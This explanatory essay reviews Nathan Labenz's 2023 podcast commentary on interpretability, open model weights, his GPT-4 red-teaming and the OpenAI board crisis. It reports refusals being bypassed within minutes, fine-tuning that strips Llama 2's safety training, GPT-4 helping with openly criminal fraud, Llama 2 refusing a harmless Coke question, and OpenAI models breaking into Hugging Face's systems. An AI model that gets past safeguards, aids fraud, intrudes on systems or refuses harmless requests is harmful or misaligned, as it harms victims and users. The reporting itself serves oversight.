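Meta later defended its releases by comparing them to open-source software, an analogy that Lawfare traces to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The comparison fails in an important way, because a programmer can find a fault in software by reading its source code, but nobody can find a fault in a model by reading its billions of weights. The show interviewed several interpretability researchers, who try to work out what those weights do.

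Arthur Conmy, who appeared on 27 July, had helped to automate a slow part of this work. Researchers had been isolating circuits by hand, a circuit being the small part of a model that produces one particular behaviour. His team's method, ACDC, searches for them as follows:

1. Researchers choose a behaviour and prompts that bring it out. One prompt states that a war lasted from 1732 to "17", and the model should continue with two digits higher than 32.
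2. They treat the model as a network of components joined by connections.
3. Starting from the output, the program takes one connection at a time and replaces the signal it carries with the signal from an altered prompt, such as one where the war began in 1701.
4. It measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. If the replacement adds less than a chosen threshold *τ* to that distance, the program removes the connection for good.
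5. The remaining connections are the circuit.

For the dates task in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all part of the circuit that researchers had already found by hand. The result depends on the prompts and on *τ*, and a person still has to work out what each component contributes. GPT-2 Small is also much smaller than GPT-4, so the experiment does not show that the method would work on the models that worried Labenz.

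Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research instead tried to make models small enough to understand. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of stories, called TinyStories, using only words that a child of three or four would know. Each request included a few randomly chosen words to vary the stories. Eldan and Li then trained models of 1 to 33 million parameters on the collection and had GPT-4 grade their writing as a teacher would. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters wrote several paragraphs of fluent, consistent English, something much larger models trained on ordinary web text often failed to do.

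The small models were also easier to interpret. Labenz described seeing the text that most strongly activated a single neuron, one of a model's basic units, and recognising at once that the neuron responded to animals. In larger models, the texts that activate one neuron often have nothing obvious in common. OpenAI had therefore used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2.

TinyStories gives some support to both sides of the argument about moats. Sernau had claimed that data quality mattered more than quantity, and Eldan and Li's models support his claim within the narrow domain of children's stories. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the data, so the work also depended on OpenAI, as Labenz had said the open chatbots did.

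### Releasing weights that nobody can recall

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, came on the show twice that summer to discuss which people and companies mattered. *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, from 11 July, covers his view of the risks and the rival camps in the debate. On 2 August he and Labenz assessed OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and argued over a suggestion by OpenAI's Jan Leike that AI had reached the level of a well-read college graduate.

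Labenz's other conversations that year show how he ranked the three. He thought OpenAI had the best models, and it had won back much of his trust. Anthropic trained Claude to criticise its own answers against written principles, and he thought the result was sometimes safer. When he asked about property tax in a Massachusetts town, ChatGPT invented a rate, while Claude worked through an example with a rate it clearly labelled as hypothetical. Meta worried him most. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, expected people to control superhuman AI without much difficulty, whereas the heads of the other leading labs had publicly acknowledged the danger.

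In July Meta had released Llama 2, this time with the weights open to the public. Labenz rated it at about the level of GPT-3.5. Meta had trained it so strictly to refuse harmful requests that, in one well-known example, it mistook a question about where to buy a Coke for one about drugs. Researchers then showed that fine-tuning on about 100 examples could remove the refusals. Labenz concluded on 80,000 Hours that publishing a model's weights makes all of its capabilities available, whatever safety training it has had.

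He thought Meta could still defend its plan to release a model as good as GPT-4, which he considered useful but not capable of causing a catastrophe. He objected to releasing the next generation, when "all bets are off", because nobody could predict what such a model would be able to do. A company can correct or switch off a model it hosts, but it cannot take back weights that thousands of people have copied.

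Defenders of openness dislike the comparison with weapons that often accompanies this argument. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries mocks the idea that AI is like a nuclear weapon which only trusted people may handle, and opposes licences for labs. He has a point about concentrated power, but it does not answer Labenz's point about recall. Artzi, whose own academic research relies on open models, grants in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that safeguards on closed models are imperfect, but argues that a pistol in a locked cabinet is still safer than one on the table. With a closed model, victims also have a company to hold responsible, as Hugging Face did after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in 2026.

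Artzi's description of open models as a lifeline for academic research suggests a better reply. Conmy's method works only for someone who can replace the signals inside a model, and OpenAI's customers can't do that with GPT-4. Labenz wanted people to understand these systems before anyone built stronger ones, but if labs keep all strong models closed, only their own staff and invited guests can do that research. The reply is convincing for models whose abilities people already know, but weaker for a new and more capable model, because the release would come before the research that might show it to be dangerous.

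Developers can publish some parts of an AI system and withhold others. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat compute, data, source code, weights and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) as separate parts. A lab could release its training data but keep its weights private, which would let outsiders check what a model had learned from and train small models themselves, as others can with TinyStories. Most outsiders still couldn't afford the computing needed to rebuild the largest models, but a rival company or a government could.

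The time gained by keeping weights closed depends on how far open models lag behind. In June 2023, Labenz estimated the lag at 18 months to two years. Lawfare later judged that Meta and other makers of open models had largely closed the gap, and thought it plausible that no meaningful difference in capability would remain.

Labenz had compared open models with those OpenAI was selling, not with its unreleased models, so the real gap in 2023 may have been wider than he said. Sernau had predicted that open models would eventually eclipse OpenAI's unless the company changed its stance. Lawfare's assessment supports his view that a technical advantage would be hard to keep, but it doesn't show open models taking the lead. The change is a problem for Labenz's argument because, if a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the world may have far less than 18 months to prepare for a similar open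 one.

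## What did Labenz reveal during the OpenAI board crisis, and how has it held up?

Labenz wanted the strongest models to stay closed, which means somebody has to supervise the companies that hold them. At OpenAI, that was the job of the board of the nonprofit that owned the company. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and removed Brockman as a director. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over briefly before the board chose Emmett Shear, who had said publicly that he feared advanced AI. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman, as Good Morning America reported, and about 750 employees, more than 95% of the staff by Labenz's estimate, threatened to leave. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Three directors left, and a compromise board took over.

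Labenz and Torenberg recorded an episode at noon Pacific time that day, before they knew whether Altman would return to OpenAI or go to Microsoft. The Cognitive Revolution released it on 22 November. Labenz, who had kept most of the story to himself for a year, also told it in his essay. Five days later Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, which replayed an hour of the episode.

### From the red team to the board

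Labenz thought the red team of autumn 2022 was weak. He counted about 30participants, of whom half were active, and most had little skill at prompting a language model. For a while he wrote about half the messages in the group's chat channel. One tester reported no improvement over GPT-3, which Labenz attributed to poor prompting. OpenAI gave little guidance and told the testers not to run benchmarks.

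OpenAI's count of more than 50 may also be right, since Labenz could count only the people he saw, and OpenAI's total may include others who worked at different times or outside that channel. He later learned that Microsoft had also been studying GPT-4 in depth. He wrote for The Cognitive Revolution that he probably would not have worked nearly as hard if he had known.

Late in the programme, OpenAI supplied a "safety" version that it expected to refuse every category of unsafe request. Labenz got past its refusals within minutes using basic techniques. The staff told him they could not reproduce his results. They also would not say what conditions the model had to meet before release, or discuss their plans for stronger ones. Labenz warned them he felt obliged to tell somebody above them. They neither encouraged him nor told him to stop.

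Labenz first consulted friends in AI safety, who had heard rumours of GPT-4 but no credible account of its abilities. They advised him to approach OpenAI's board because it included people who took long-term safety seriously. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard it was good, but had not used it. Labenz remembers the reply as "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to", although he admits he has replayed the moment so often that his memory may have altered it. He urged the board member to try the model and find out whether OpenAI's controls were keeping up with the model's capabilities.

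Another red teamer then told OpenAI about Labenz's conversations. Labenz believes this person feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more. The staff running the project called Labenz to a video meeting, told him that talking to outsiders was inappropriate, and removed him from the programme. After speaking to OpenAI's team, the board member wrote to him that he was guilty of "indiscretions" and that the matter would now stay inside the company.

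OpenAI had an understandable complaint, since Labenz had described a secret product to people outside the company. But the board member relied on the team whose safety work Labenz had questioned, and that team then advised the board member not to trust him. This reliance was a serious weakness in oversight. All of this comes from Labenz, who named nobody, so outsiders cannot ask the others involved for their versions.

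### What he left out in March

In the March episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz had said only that "eventually the program wound down". He mentioned sending reports to OpenAI's wider leadership, but not the board member or his own removal from the programme. A listener would have assumed it ended for everyone.

After his removal, Labenz considered going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress, but decided he could always tell the story later. He told 80,000 Hours that once OpenAI's conduct had reassured him, publishing the story would have looked like an attack on the company. In November everybody was trying to understand the firing, and he thought his experience would help.

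Labenz also admitted that he had kept quiet about one fault in GPT-4, partly to avoid encouraging crime and partly because he feared damaging his relationship with OpenAI. The company featured Waymark on its website, and he had already experienced what he called "a little bit of tit for tat". His listeners in March knew that he was a customer, but not that OpenAI had punished him for escalating a concern, which they needed to know to judge his praise of the company.

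### How OpenAI won back his trust

Labenz's praise for OpenAI was sincere and takes up much of the November episode. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 instead of the stronger GPT-4. Labenz immediately tried his old red-team requests and found that the safeguards, though far from perfect, now took some effort to break. He inferred that OpenAI was testing its safety methods on a weaker model first, and he wrote to tell the staff how pleased he was. They later acknowledged that they had learned from the first red team and would run the next one differently.

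In January 2023 Altman said publicly that the worst outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us". In July OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which had four years and a fifth of the company's computing power to work out how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI and other leading labs also made voluntary commitments at the White House, including independent testing of models before release, which Labenz had recommended in his red-team report. In August he wrote to Wiblin that he could hardly imagine "a much better game board" for the arrival of human-level AI.

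The fault Labenz had kept quiet about was that GPT-4 would help with fraud even when the request made the criminal purpose explicit. He had reported it during the red teaming, yet every version complied until GPT-4 Turbo, released that November. Turbo refused the blatant request but accepted a subtler one. Labenz had repeated the test after each update and reported the result, and OpenAI had thanked him each time. He acknowledged that criminals could by then get similar help from altered copies of Llama 2, so the practical harm may have been small. But OpenAI had known about the fault for a year and, in his view, could have fixed it with little effort.

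Wiblin asked Labenz how he had gone from alarm to approval. Labenz replied that OpenAI's safety work had always been better than it looked from inside the red team. He had feared that the company was negligent but found that it was making a serious effort, though he added that a reasonable effort might still be inadequate. He also praised Altman for refusing to use competition with China as an excuse to rush. He objected mainly to OpenAI making "AGI focus" its first core value. He thought this bordered on ideology, because the company was treating the goal as settled when it did not yet know how to pursue it safely.

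### One meeting as evidence of a lack of candour

Labenz was sure the directors had real reasons for firing Altman, and he rejected the claim that they were cultists. But he could not understand how they had expected to act without explaining themselves. They did not try to persuade the staff, and so lost the support of nearly all of them. He wrote that the board had used its one emergency power, that Altman would come back stronger than before, and that part of the technology industry had turned against AI safety altogether.

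Labenz suggested that his own meeting with a board member might help explain what the board meant by a lack of candour. If Altman had failed to make clear that GPT-4 needed their attention, the directors might well have begun to distrust him. Labenz was confident that the board member would have tried the model if anyone had conveyed how important it was.

The meeting is weak evidence for this. The board member had seen GPT-4 demonstrated and expected to get access on request, so OpenAI had not hidden it. The director hadn't tried the company's most important product, but the reason may have been poor briefing or simply a lack of curiosity, and Labenz himself blamed both sides. He had also spoken to only one director. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, sat on the same board and already knew about GPT-4. Labenz thought his story had at most "planted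 a seed", and that other people had probably raised similar concerns.

By the time 80,000 Hours released the interview in December, almost every party to the dispute denied that it was about safety or the pace of development. Wiblin told listeners that these denials were in some tension with Labenz's explanation. He suggested that the directors could have doubted the seriousness or integrity of OpenAI's leaders without opposing any particular decision about safety.

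### What the directors and executives said later

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the old board fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The finding about the board's reasons concerns what the directors believed, and it doesn't establish that Altman had misled them.

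WilmerHale's findings also supported Labenz's complaint about how the board had acted. The firm found that the directors had rushed, without warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond to the board's concerns, and had not foreseen the turmoil. OODA Loop (2024) reported that OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check the evidence.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had voted to fire Altman and then lost her own seat, gave examples on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it outright, and that the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* reports her saying that he also did not disclose that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he often gave the board inaccurate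 information about safety processes, so it could not tell how well they were working. OpenAI said in response that it was disappointed she "continues to revisit these issues".

Toner's account is compatible with WilmerHale's finding about product safety. Directors can have no complaint about a particular product and still decide they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety, which is close to what Wiblin had suggested.

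ChatGPT came out only weeks after Labenz met with the board member, and Toner's example is stronger than his because the directors had no advance notice of the launch. It also complicates his change of heart, because the launch began to restore his trust in OpenAI. He saw the choice of a weaker model as a sign of caution. Labenz could judge only the product, but Toner was also judging how the company had treated the board, and she saw the launch as an example of Altman keeping information from it.

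In 2025 Toner appeared on Labenz's show, in the episode *Helen Toner*. She said that confidentiality obligations and legal proceedings still limited what she could discuss, but that she was not hiding a more shocking secret. She called reports that a research breakthrough called Q* had influenced the board "totally false". That counts against one of Labenz's guesses from 2023, when he listed several possible breakthroughs. Another of his guesses, that Altman had pursued other ventures in ways that contradicted what he told the board, is closer to her complaint about the fund.

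By then, Labenz had become more critical of Altman. In his essay, he had written that Altman "probably wasn't outright lying" and that he would trust him more than most people to make the right decisions about AI. But when he introduced Toner, he said it was important to keep reminding Washington that Altman had not been consistently candid with his board.

One of Labenz's biggest unanswered questions in 2023 was why Sutskever had turned against Altman. An answer emerged in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's founding mission. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing the board a memo that accused Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About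 ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been weighing his concerns for about a year. Toner testified that Sutskever's approach was a starting point for the decision, and that the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than any single cause. Labenz was therefore right not to give his own warning much weight.

Murati's testimony comes closest to what had worried Labenz in 2022. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes her account of a new model that was due for review by OpenAI's internal safety board. Altman told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the review, and she did not believe he was telling the truth. Murati now runs a rival AI company, and her example concerns what Altman told an executive, not the directors. But she was under oath, and her statement was specific enough for the lawyers to confirm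 or contradict.

Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He also doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason for his firing, according to the Daily Journal. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case was about OpenAI's turn from charity to business, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors. On that question, the sworn testimony of three of Altman's former colleagues supports Labenz's inference much better than Labenz's anecdote did.

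### The missing computing power

Labenz had been especially impressed by the Superalignment pledge. He valued it at tens of millions of dollars, perhaps up to a hundred million, and thought the four-year deadline provided "some accountability". OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after ten months.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Most of the sources said the problem grew worse after the board crisis, when Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, stopped working at the company. One said the problem had existed from the start. Leike resigned two days after Sutskever's formal departure and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI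 did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The pledge was ambiguous. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", and one source said the team never learned how to calculate that. It could mean 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until mid-2026 and still kept its word. The pledge also covered only computing power secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more. Labenz left out that limit when he described the pledge on the show as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources.

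### Protecting the people who test models

Labenz made two main proposals based on his experience. First, he wanted the government to guarantee that a company could not cut off red teamers for reporting concerns, and he urged testing organisations to write similar protections into their contracts. Second, he suggested requiring any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to let the public red-team it during training. The company could keep its methods secret, but people would learn what the model could do.

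The first proposal needs a clear rule about whom a tester may tell. Protecting reports to directors or regulators would have covered Labenz's meeting with the board member, but might not have covered his talks with friends, which OpenAI gave as its reason for removing him. A company could avoid much of the problem by naming an independent contact at the start, since Labenz went to outsiders only after the staff refused to answer him.

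Public testing during training is harder to defend, because it would give strangers access to models stronger than GPT-4 before developers had finished the models' safety training. Vetted testers allowed to publish their findings would provide much of the same information at less risk.

OpenAI has adopted part of what he wanted. After the WilmerHale review, it set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. Kahn also reported that departing employees had been signing agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Once the terms became public, Altman said OpenAI had never enforced them and would change the paperwork.

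In September 2025, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Labenz had used. It forbids them to retaliate against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger. This protection would not have covered Labenz, who was an unpaid tester from a customer's company. The Act also does not require developers to open their models to the public during training.
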